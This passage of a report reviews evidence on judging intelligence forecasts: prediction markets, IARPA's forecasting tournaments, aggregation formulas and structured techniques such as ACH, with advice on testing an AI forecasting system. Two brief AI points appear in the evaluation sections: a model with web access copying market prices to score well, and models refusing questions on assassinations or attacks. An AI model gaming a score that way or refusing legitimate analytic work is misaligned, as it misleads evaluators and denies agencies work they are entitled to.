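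In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius had already made a bolder claim, that the top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for analysts who could read secret intercepts. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, so his figure must have come from other data, perhaps the previous year's results.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirm that the winning method in Goldstein's comparison used a pool of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. They add that nobody has data from that study comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

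The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The Good Judgment method took each person's latest probability, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the average towards 0 or 100 per cent. The classified market's forecast was simply its price. The project also ran its own market, with forecasters who had no access to classified information, and it did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. So the outsiders were worse than the analysts, level with them or a third better, depending on how the researchers combined their forecasts.

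Goldstein and colleagues also chose the winning method after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favour, though they reported that several other Good Judgment methods came within 2 per cent of it.

The classified market may not have measured how well experts with secret information can forecast. Christian Ruhl, who commented on the review by technicalities and colleagues, notes that traders may have been forecasting outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa trading on the price of the rouble during his lunch break. Secret information may also have helped little on the questions asked.

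A fair test would have asked analysts for their probabilities and combined them in the same way. There is some reason to think this would have improved their forecasts. In *Are markets more accurate than polls*, participants had to state a probability before each trade on a geopolitical event. When combined with a good formula, these probabilities were at least as accurate as the market price, and using both was more accurate than using the price alone. An agency that runs a market can get this benefit by adding a field for traders' probabilities to the trading screen.

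The two markets tied, so access to secret information gave the analysts no visible advantage over volunteers reading the news, at least on these questions and with this method. This claim is much narrower than the one in the newspapers, but it should still bother an agency that assumes its secrets make its forecasts better.

### A running baseline for an AI system

A market can give an evaluator an outside measure of how hard each question was at the time, which the Canadian audit lacked. Suppose an AI system gives Northland's exercise an 85 per cent chance, and the exercise takes place. If the market price that morning was 84, the system gets little credit. If the price was 40, the system either had information the traders lacked or guessed better. Over a few hundred questions, the gap between its Brier score and the market's shows whether its forecasts add anything to the market's.

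The evaluator has to stop the system from copying prediction markets, because a model with web access can repeat a commercial market's price and score as well as the market without exercising any judgment. Blocking market sites helps, though the odds also appear in news articles.

The system can still be useful if its score only equals the market's. Suppose the market gives 50 per cent to an event that happens and 20 per cent to one that doesn't, while the system gives 80 and 50. Both have a Brier score of 0.145. Averaging the two forecasts gives 65 and 35 per cent, and the score improves to about 0.12. If averaging helps over a long run of questions, the system's forecasts contain information that the market's lack, and an agency would benefit from using both.

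Prices can also help evaluate warnings that change events. If the price of an invasion contract drops from 65 cents to 35 on the day the ally announces its brigade, the evaluator has dated evidence that informed people thought the response mattered. But if the price stayed low while the system put the risk of invasion at 70 per cent, the traders may have expected the ally to act. The evaluator would need contracts conditional on whether the ally acts to tell this apart from a false alarm.

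A price is a poor baseline when few people trade. With the market maker described above, a purchase of 40 contracts moves the price from 50 to 60 per cent if b is 100. If b is 10, the same purchase moves it to 98, and if b is 1,000, only to 51. In a small market, the operator must choose between a price that one enthusiast can distort and one that barely responds to news. This problem is especially likely in classified markets because so few people have access. The evaluator should record next to each price how many people have traded on the question and the date of the last trade, and should leave out prices set by only two or three traders.

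If bots running on the same model as the system under test trade in the market, the price partly reflects the system's own judgment, so agreement between the two proves nothing. Bots could also trade on every question and build up enough points to dominate the prices. Even a bot that only trades on the system's assessments would pull the price towards those assessments. The evaluator should take the price from just before the assessment comes out, and ask the operator to label automated accounts. It would be safer still to keep one market for people only, or to ask a fixed group of analysts for their probabilities every week.

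Somebody also has to write each question and judge its outcome, and the cost of that work had already limited Hanson's team to a single region. Most key judgments in an AI system's papers will never have a market price to compare with, and a market that covers only the judgments that are easiest to phrase as questions would give the system a baseline on the wrong subjects. An agency with money for fifty questions should choose them from the judgments its readers are most likely to act on.

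## Forecasting tournaments run by IARPA

The volunteers whose forecasts researchers compared with the classified market were taking part in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), IARPA created the tournament in response to a report for the National Academy of Sciences that had urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts.

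### How the tournament worked

Five research teams competed, each recruiting its own volunteers, collecting their probabilities and combining them into one forecast per question. According to the government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams sent daily forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against the outcomes. They also competed against a benchmark group, whose forecast was the plain average of its members' probabilities. IARPA wanted an improvement of more than 50 per cent over the state of the art.

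The intelligence agencies chose the questions, about a hundred a year, on subjects from oil prices to changes of leader in Zimbabwe. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office" before 1 January 2012. The wording covered every way of leaving office, so nobody could argue later about whether a resignation counted. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

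The evaluator calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open, then averaged the scores over days and questions. Lower scores are better, so this method rewards forecasters who are right early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens on the last day. A forecaster who says 40 per cent for 60 days and then 90 per cent scores 0.22, while one who moves to 90 per cent after 20 days scores 0.08.

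Averaging a forecaster's daily errors over the days a question is open can reward exaggeration, because questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" close as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question lasts at most two days, and on each day the event has a 20 per cent chance of happening if it hasn't already. The honest forecast on the first morning is 36 per cent. But that forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens that day and only half of it otherwise, so the forecaster expects the best score by saying 47 per cent. An evaluator can remove this incentive by always dividing the total error by the planned number of days and counting the days after an early close as zero error.

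### The winner's margin

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method beat the simple average of the project's control group by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent. The government's case study puts the project's lead over the benchmark at about 70 per cent, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the project beat individual rival teams by 35 to 72 per cent.

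These figures differ partly because they use different baselines. All of them come from the sponsor or from people connected with the winner, but an outside evaluator did the scoring. IARPA (2017) also released millions of the project's forecasts so that others could check them.

The project's best method was also on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of its daily forecasts. This figure counts every day separately, so it is not directly comparable with the Canadian analysts' 94 per cent. A question open for a year counts many more times than one open for a week, and the last days before a deadline are often easy to forecast.

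### What made forecasters better

The project ran experiments inside the tournament, which makes it more informative than a contest that only identifies a winner. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course on probability, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in online teams of up to 15 or 25 people, depending on the year, who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

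At the end of the first year, the researchers took the best 2 per cent of forecasters, 60 people, and put them in five elite teams. They called them superforecasters. The second year's results, halved to fit the 0 to 1 scale, were as follows, with lower scores better:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
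| In teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters did about as well in a question's first week as untrained people working alone did in its last week. Teamwork helped throughout, but training added little for people already in teams, except in the middle weeks. The table is only a rough guide because volunteers chose which questions to answer. The researchers corrected for this in their main analysis by comparing each score with everyone else's on the same question. They found clear benefits from training and from teamwork in both years.

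Tetlock and colleagues estimated that better recruitment, training, and teams or prediction markets each improved forecasts by roughly 10 per cent. Better formulas for combining the forecasts added 35 per cent over plain averaging, more than any of the other changes.

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the first two years of the experiments with a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying ability. After controlling for other variables, it found that the effects of teams and training on ability mostly shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed. Mellers and colleagues had already checked whether people in teams simply forecast later or updated more often, and the benefits remained. The two analyses partly measure different things, since a team could produce better forecasts without making its members any more able. This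 matters little to an agency that only wants good forecasts, but an agency that hopes a short course will permanently improve its analysts should be less confident.

### Superforecasters from one year to the next

The 60 did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites two figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. About 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2 per cent expected from luck alone. Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65.

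That second figure, a correlation of 0.65, leaves some room for luck. Someone two standard deviations better than average in one year should be about 1.3 better in the next. The superforecasters did not fall back toward the average, which suggests that something in the second year helped them, and the elite teams are the obvious candidate. People were not randomly assigned to those teams, so the effect of good colleagues can't be separated from the effect of selection or of being called a superforecaster. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and ask how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same label.

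The superforecasters also worked much harder. They averaged 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions a year, compared with 61. A later review, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), calls frequent updating the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. Political knowledge, intelligence and open-mindedness mattered too.

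*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also treats skill as a stable trait, and reports that intelligence tests taken beforehand consistently predicted accuracy. Past scores are therefore a sensible basis for choosing forecasters, but the scoring needs to continue because three in ten of the best will drop out of the top group within a year.

### Combining many forecasts into one

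The project's most successful formula works on odds. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so 80 per cent is 4 to 1. With n forecasters:

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

P = Oᵃ / (1 + Oᵃ)

Here oᵢ is the odds that forecaster i gives, and wᵢ is that forecaster's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for recent forecasts and for people who have better records or put in more effort. The second line is the formula that Mandel and Barnes used to correct the Canadian analysts' forecasts. A value of a above 1 pushes the combined forecast away from 50 per cent, which researchers call extremising. The project estimated a from its own data.

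Suppose three people give forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The third has the best record and gets half the weight, and the other two get a quarter each. The combined odds are 2.74 to 1, or 73 per cent. If a is 2, these odds are squared to 7.48 to 1, and the final forecast is 88 per cent, higher than any of the three gave.

Moving the average forecast further from 50 per cent makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If five people have all read the same article and each says 70 per cent, the combined forecast should still be 70 per cent. If they all started from 50 per cent and each reached 70 per cent using a different, independent piece of evidence, the five pieces together justify about 99 per cent. A real crowd falls somewhere between these two cases, and the parameter *a* represents where.

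Extremising can worsen the score on any single question. The government's case study mentions moving an average of 70 per cent to 90. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.01, and if it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.81. The change improves the score on average only if events that the crowd puts at 70 per cent happen more than 80 per cent of the time. One expert told AI Impacts that the method's success in the tournament had been a fluke, and that one should expect small gains most of the time and occasional big losses. Extremising also does little to improve superforecasters' predictions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that in the fourth year, a prediction market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the project's formula applied to everyone.

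For warnings of rare events the formula can go badly wrong, because it pushes forecasts away from 50 per cent rather than from the base rate. Suppose invasions like the one Eastmark fears have a base rate of 5 per cent, and two analysts each hold an independent secret report that raises their estimate to 30 per cent. Combining the two reports gives a probability of about 78 per cent, but the formula, with a set to 2, cuts the forecast to 16 per cent. An agency that wants early warning should therefore measure how far each forecaster has moved from the base rate.

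### Adding machines

IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether people and computer models together could forecast better than people alone. IARPA set out the plan in *HFC Proposers Day* (2016), and the first trial took place in 2018. Beger and Ward (2018) report in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* that volunteers, paid online workers and an automated statistical model all made forecasts on more than 150 questions in that trial.

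USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) names two finalists, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and Raytheon BBN. Its example questions include whether a G7 country would attack Syria by a certain date and how much crude oil Venezuela would produce in a month. The institute's system, SAGE, showed volunteers the models' forecasts as a starting point. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* explains that SAGE then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records. SAGE's main test had 1,085 users and 398 questions.

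The programme ended in May 2020. IARPA reports a 10 per cent gain in accuracy over the best human-only systems. The gain was much smaller than ACE's, but the baseline was harder to beat. On a Brier score of 0.15, a 10 per cent gain is only 0.015, and detecting it takes about 350 shared questions even if the standard deviation of the difference in scores is as low as 0.1.

Forecasting systems have changed a great deal since the competition. A model that extrapolates from past data can forecast Venezuelan oil output, but no comparable data series exists for attacks by G7 countries on Syria. A language model can read the news and give a probability for either question, so it may no longer be true that models handle the data and people handle everything else. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a recent review, still says that AI does worse than people where data are sparse and the situation is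 complex. Live contests between people and current systems are a better test of that claim than the competition's results from before 2020.

### What tournaments leave out

Tournament questions have to close soon and have clear answers, so they often don't cover what ministers need to know. For example, a minister may want to know what China wants in the East China Sea, while the tournament question is whether anyone will die there by December.

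In its first year, the project asked almost exactly that question, whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught fishing illegally, stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The question resolved as "yes", and trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. No forecaster could have foreseen the stabbing, and it was little evidence of whether the region's governments were moving towards conflict.

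The time horizon is another limit. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, and many national estimates forecast several years ahead on subjects that change faster than nuclear programmes or borders.

A probability also gives no explanation. If a crowd puts the chance that Northland attacks at 30 per cent, Eastmark's ally still doesn't know whether sending a brigade would deter the attack or provoke it. The volunteers did exchange reasons, and *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* found that teams that cooperated more and reasoned explicitly about probability did better, but the tournament scored only their probabilities.

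The organisers have two replies. One, which Tetlock calls Bayesian question clustering, is to ask a cluster of small questions that bear on the large one. But, as with the reservists in the earlier example, nobody scores the link between the small questions and the large one.

The other reply, which Tetlock and colleagues make, is to have people with rival theories forecast the same questions, having agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory. This goes some way towards testing an explanation. Suppose one analyst thinks Northland's president only wants to frighten Eastmark's voters, and another thinks he is preparing to invade:

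| Question | "Frighten the voters" | "Prepare to invade" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland calls up reservists by August | 20% | 80% | yes |
| It builds field hospitals near the border by September | 10% | 70% | no |
| Its brigades go home within a month of the election | 80% | 20% | yes |

The first analyst's Brier score is 0.23 and the second's is 0.39, so the evidence favours the first explanation. No single outcome could have settled which explanation was right, and even these scores are only weak evidence because all the questions depend on one president. Still, a minister could learn more from this table than from a single probability of invasion, because it shows which developments should change her mind.

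### Why the agencies did not take it up

Tetlock and Mellers put the cost of the research at $5 million a year, well under a thousandth of the agencies' total budget. The officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed about the classified market and the tournament mostly blamed the agencies' limited use of these methods on a lack of career rewards, the absence of an office responsible for them, and too little demand from decision-makers.

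The government's case study also notes that analysts seldom learn to think in numbers and may be reluctant to give forecasts that can be scored. IARPA's researchers avoided this reluctance by keeping forecasters anonymous, but an agency that wants to promote its best forecasters has to know who they are. Four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough volunteers for the forecasting, which took about an hour a week.

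Srinivasan, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, argued in his master's thesis, *Crowd-Based Techniques to Improve Intelligence Analysis* (2018), that analysts will probably ignore any method that doesn't fit their workplace culture. He proposed a pilot tournament inside the agencies to persuade analysts. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, since almost any failure to adopt a method can be blamed on culture.

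Tetlock and Mellers describe a more specific obstacle to scoring forecasts. When politicians attack analysts for missing an event, the easiest response is to warn more readily next time, and when they attack a false alarm, the easiest response is to warn less. Either change satisfies the critics without making analysts more accurate. Scoring would show whether the agency had improved or had only swapped one kind of error for the other, but the benefits take years to appear, and the agency faces its next hearing before then.

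### What to copy when testing AI

Evaluators of an AI system can avoid most of these obstacles, because the system has no career to protect and can answer a hundred questions a day. They should copy the parts of ACE that made its results believable.

The control group matters most. A Brier score of 0.12 means little unless the agency knows what score it would have got without the system, so a dozen analysts should answer the same questions without AI, and the evaluator should average their forecasts. It is also worth randomly assigning some analysts to work with the system, as the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to its training course. That would show whether the system improves analysts' forecasts, which comparing the system with unaided analysts cannot.

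Neither the analysts nor the system should choose which questions to answer. The project's volunteers chose their own, and the researchers could adjust for differences in difficulty because hundreds of people answered each question. One system and a few analysts would produce too few scores on each question to judge how hard it was.

The evaluator should record when each forecast arrived. Untrained people working alone made errors more than 40 per cent smaller in a question's last week than in its first, though their ability had not changed, so a system that answers a week later than the analysts has an unfair advantage. A system may also score better because it updates its forecasts daily, which is useful. But a minister usually reads an assessment once, so the evaluator should score the first forecast separately from the daily average.

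Finally, the evaluator must score every question, including those the system declines to answer. Some models may refuse questions about assassinations or attacks, which are among those an intelligence agency cares about most. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions with a Brier score of 0.10 and refuses the rest. If the evaluator treats each refusal as a forecast of 50 per cent, the score worsens to 0.13. The report should give both scores and list the refused questions.

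## Judging the method: structured techniques and tradecraft grades

No tournament can score the claim that Northland's president wants to frighten Eastmark's voters, and the minister has to decide this week whether to believe it. Agencies therefore also judge how an analyst reached a claim. They can do this on the day the paper arrives, for every sentence in it, including conditional claims whose condition is never met. Judging the reasoning also seems fairer to the analyst, who controls it but can't control the chance events that affect whether her forecast comes true.

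But good method is only worth grading if it makes judgments more accurate or helps the reader in some other way, such as by showing what a claim rests on. Agencies have mostly assumed that it does. After the September 2001 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, reformers blamed the intelligence failures partly on biased thinking, and American and British agencies made structured analytic techniques a standard part of training. Even so, in a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, about a third said they never used the techniques.

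### The main techniques

In a key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions behind a judgment, look for evidence for and against each one, and ask what would follow if it were wrong. For example, an analyst might say that Northland is not about to invade because it has no field hospitals near the border. She is assuming that its army would need them. If the army could use the civilian hospitals in a nearby city, the lack of field hospitals is very weak evidence against an invasion.

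In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the agency's view whether or not she believes the argument. Marchio recounts that American agencies tried to make the practice routine after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. A related exercise, Team A/Team B, gives two groups rival explanations to defend.

Scenario analysis describes several possible futures instead of one. Analysts often pick two uncertain forces, such as the result of Eastmark's election and the health of Northland's economy, and combine them into four scenarios. They may add indicators, observable signs that one scenario is becoming more likely.

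Devil's advocacy and scenarios have both done badly in some tests. The RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) cites academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not always lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in what they already believed. It also cites two experiments by Tetlock in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. One likely reason is that people give an event a higher total probability when they consider its parts separately. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, students estimated the probability of a terrorist attack by Al Qaeda and of one by anybody else, and the two estimates added up, on average, to 2.4 times their estimate for a terrorist attack by anyone.

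Defenders of scenarios reply that the agencies use them to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. This is fair as long as nobody attaches probabilities to the scenarios, but some readers will want probabilities.

### A matrix for Northland

Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more than any other structured technique. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits a favoured explanation and to play down the rest. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and every relevant piece of evidence in a matrix. She takes one piece of evidence at a time and rates how well it fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She then sets aside evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well and adds up only the negative ratings.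 She treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

Suppose the analyst wants to know why Northland's brigades are at the border:

| Evidence | Frighten the voters | Prepare an invasion | Hold a routine exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brigades have moved to the border since May | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| State television shows their tanks every evening | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Field hospitals have arrived behind them | −2 | +2 | −1 |
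| The army has cancelled leave until after Eastmark's election | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| An informant says the brigades will go home the day after the election | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −2 | −3 | −4 |

The brigades' movement fits all three hypotheses, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The other four items leave "frighten the voters" with the least evidence against it, so the analyst provisionally concludes that the president is bluffing.

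ACH then requires her to ask which items the conclusion depends on, which is probably the most useful step in the method. The informant is new and unproven, and a government planning a surprise attack would want its neighbours to hear exactly what he says. If she removes his report, the totals become −2, −1 and −4, and invasion becomes the leading hypothesis. She should tell the minister that the reassuring conclusion depends on one doubtful informant, and ask for better information about him.

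The matrix has a serious flaw, though, because it ignores base rates. The handbook of the UK Ministry of Defence tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Suppose the analyst answers that question with numbers, and also knows that out of 100 similar build-ups in the past, 33 were meant to intimidate, 2 led to invasions and 65 were exercises:

| | Frighten the voters | Prepare an invasion | Hold a routine exercise |
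|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before the evidence | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Chance of nightly television coverage | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of field hospitals | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of cancelled leave | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Result without the informant | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of the informant's report | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Result with the informant | 84% | 6% | 10% |

To get each result, she multiplies down the column and rescales the three products so that they add up to 100 per cent. This assumes that the items are independent of each other under any one hypothesis. Without the informant, the matrix ranks invasion first, while the calculation gives it only a 25 per cent chance. But 25 per cent is more than twelve times the base rate, and the minister would want to know that. She can't learn it from the matrix, which only ranks the hypotheses. However, the analyst has to guess most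 of the numbers in the calculation.

The ratings can also be arbitrary. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against one hypothesis and three items count more strongly against another. All three analysts score the first hypothesis −5. They score the second −6, −5 or −3, depending on how readily each gives a −2 rather than a −1. This produces three different rankings even though the analysts agree about the evidence.

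### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran the most informative test of ACH with 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half the analysts, chosen at random, took their organisation's ACH training and then used the method on a problem. The other half solved the same problem however they liked and took the training afterwards.

The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts also knew twelve facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. Assuming the traits were independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

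The analysts who used ACH missed these figures by an average of 26 points, compared with 21 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from ACH being about 2 points better to 11 points worse. The experiment doesn't prove that ACH does harm, but any benefit on this task is probably small.

Neither group did well. Random numbers would have missed by 33 points on average. Someone who ignored all twelve facts and copied the four population shares would have missed by only about 10.

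Part of the error came from probabilities that did not add up to 100 per cent. Each analyst's four probabilities totalled 177 per cent on average in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the control group. Statistical correction did far more for accuracy than training. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100 per cent and then averaged the figures of all 50 analysts, the error fell by 61 per cent.

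ACH did help with one step, judging which facts were useful. The trained analysts' ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But the trained analysts who rated the facts best were no more accurate than the rest of their group.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) may explain why. It examines the notes that the same 50 analysts wrote while they worked, so it is further evidence from the same experiment, not an independent test.

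| What the notes showed | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on particular items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most weighed the evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did, which is arguably more sensible than the rule. The third row is the most awkward for ACH's supporters, because they say the method makes an analyst's reasoning visible. In nine of the 25 cases, a supervisor who checked the final matrix would not have seen the reasoning behind the conclusion.

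Practitioners object that real problems never come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should work better on murkier problems when it doesn't help on a simple one. I find this only partly convincing. Heuer wanted analysts to think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, but this task gave them all four explanations at the start, so it could not show whether ACH helps with that.

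### Other tests of competing hypotheses

The other experiments are mostly discouraging too. Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario in 2019 and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In a trial with 191 law students, those who used ACH rated a suspect's guilt much as the others did. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, by Karvetski and Mandel, used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. The ACH group's probabilities were again no more consistent with each other than the control group's.

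Older results are mixed. An experiment at MITRE in 2004 found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no intelligence background, partly because the professionals showed less of it to begin with. In a study published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, Robert Folker gave analysts at military intelligence centres two problems. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy on one but made little difference on the other.

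In 2017, before most of these experiments, Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence on twelve core techniques and judged that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call that verdict unwarranted. The studies behind it were very small (one had 24 people, another had nine groups of three students), and several had no proper control group. The later experiments support Mandel and colleagues, but Mandel's research group ran several of them, so more tests by other teams would help.

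Analysts may also need ACH less than Heuer thought. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets had to choose between hypotheses, 66 per cent weighed the evidence for and against, and 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence.

### What RAND found in real papers

Artner and colleagues read 63 finished intelligence papers: 29 CIA assessments, 14 papers by the National Intelligence Council, and 20 by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Eighteen showed signs of a structured technique, most often scenarios.

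Those papers considered a wider range of outcomes. The others tended to forecast only that current trends would continue, and did not question the assumptions behind that forecast. Abbot Smith had found the same fault in the worst estimates of the 1950s, so a technique that makes analysts consider change could be valuable even if it doesn't improve the average forecast.

But Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the papers were right. They compared them on tradecraft standards, one of which rewards alternative analysis, so papers built around scenarios had an advantage. The reviewers also knew which papers used a structured technique. Artner and colleagues call the study a pilot and warn against applying its conclusions to intelligence products in general. They also criticize most of the scenario papers for not explaining how the analysts chose the scenarios, although transparency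 is one of the main arguments for the techniques.

### Critics and defenders

Welton Chang and colleagues, including Mandel and Tetlock, argued in 2018 that a bias usually has an opposite, and that structured techniques correct for only one of the two. An analyst who learns to distrust her favourite hypothesis may come to distrust a correct one, and agencies don't measure whether this has happened. Chang and colleagues also doubted that breaking a problem into small ratings makes judgments more consistent, because each rating can itself be arbitrary. The tribes experiment supports that doubt, since only one of its 25 trained analysts applied the rating scale consistently.

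Practitioners defend the techniques on more modest grounds. The director of Australia's National Intelligence Academy, writing for the APS Academy, which trains public servants, says they slow thinking down, which reduces biases without eliminating them. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values them because they show a commander the assumptions and rejected alternatives, so the commander can judge how solid the assessment is. Neither benefit shows up in an accuracy score. But the commander benefits only if the written steps are the ones the analyst took.

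Structured techniques take time, and many of the people RAND interviewed said they were too slow for papers with short deadlines. That counts against a weaker defence Mandel and colleagues often met, that the techniques are imperfect but can't do any harm. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that generic methods don't help an analyst interpret a report, because that takes knowledge of the country and of how the report reached her.

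In the late 2010s, IARPA's CREATE programme tried to build something better by combining structured reasoning with teamwork. It funded four university teams. The team at Monash University in Australia built BARD, a system in which small groups draw a diagram of causes and evidence and the software calculates the probabilities, much as in the second Northland table. In a test with 256 people, researchers randomly assigned 58 to work alone with ordinary software and the rest to 25 teams using BARD. On three reasoning problems, the teams did better than the people working alone by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, a very large effect.

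This is the strongest evidence that some kind of structure can help. But BARD's users worked in teams of six to nine and the others worked alone, so the test can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of having more people. The problems also had calculable answers, unlike most questions about a foreign president's motives.

### Grading a paper against the standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has a group called Analytic Integrity and Standards, which checks a sample of finished papers against the nine standards in ICD 203. Marchio joined it in 2006 and led the rewriting of the directive in 2014. He also shows that the agencies still use product evaluation criteria from 1975. Here is how a grader might mark the four-sentence Northland paper from the start of this report:

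| Standard | The Northland paper |
|---|---|
| Describes the quality of its sources | Names no sources |
| Expresses and explains uncertainty | Uses "very likely" and "probably" without giving reasons |
| Separates evidence from assumptions and judgments | Presents the troop movement and the president's motive in the same way |
| Analyses alternatives | Rules out an invasion in half a sentence |
| Is relevant to the reader and covers implications | Warns about the strait, which matters to the ally's decision |
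| Argues clearly and logically | Is clear but contains no argument |
| Explains changes from earlier judgments | Does not mention any |
| Makes accurate judgments | Nobody can tell yet |
| Uses visual material where appropriate | Has no map |

The published rating scale runs from poor to excellent, and this paper would score low on most criteria even if every claim in it came true. A longer paper that made the same claims but added a map and a page on sources would score much higher.

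Grades are also useful only if graders agree with each other. In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 trained raters use a rubric based on ICD 203 to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Despite the training, the reliability of a single rater's grades was poor. The reliability of averages over groups of raters was good to excellent, and the researchers recommend at least three raters for each report.

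A standard formula shows why averaging helps so much:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and R is the reliability of the average of k graders. If r is 0.4, R is 0.67 for three graders and 0.80 for six. But averaging reduces only random differences between graders. If they all favour long papers, their average will too, however high R is.

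It is still largely unknown whether higher grades go with greater accuracy. According to Artner and colleagues, the agencies' grading programmes do not try to assess accuracy, although the directive lists it as a standard. The closest thing to evidence is a small result in the tribes experiment. Of the five analysts who applied their own rating rule consistently, four chose the correct tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who were inconsistent. Five people are far too few to settle the question, and consistency is only a small part of what graders look for.

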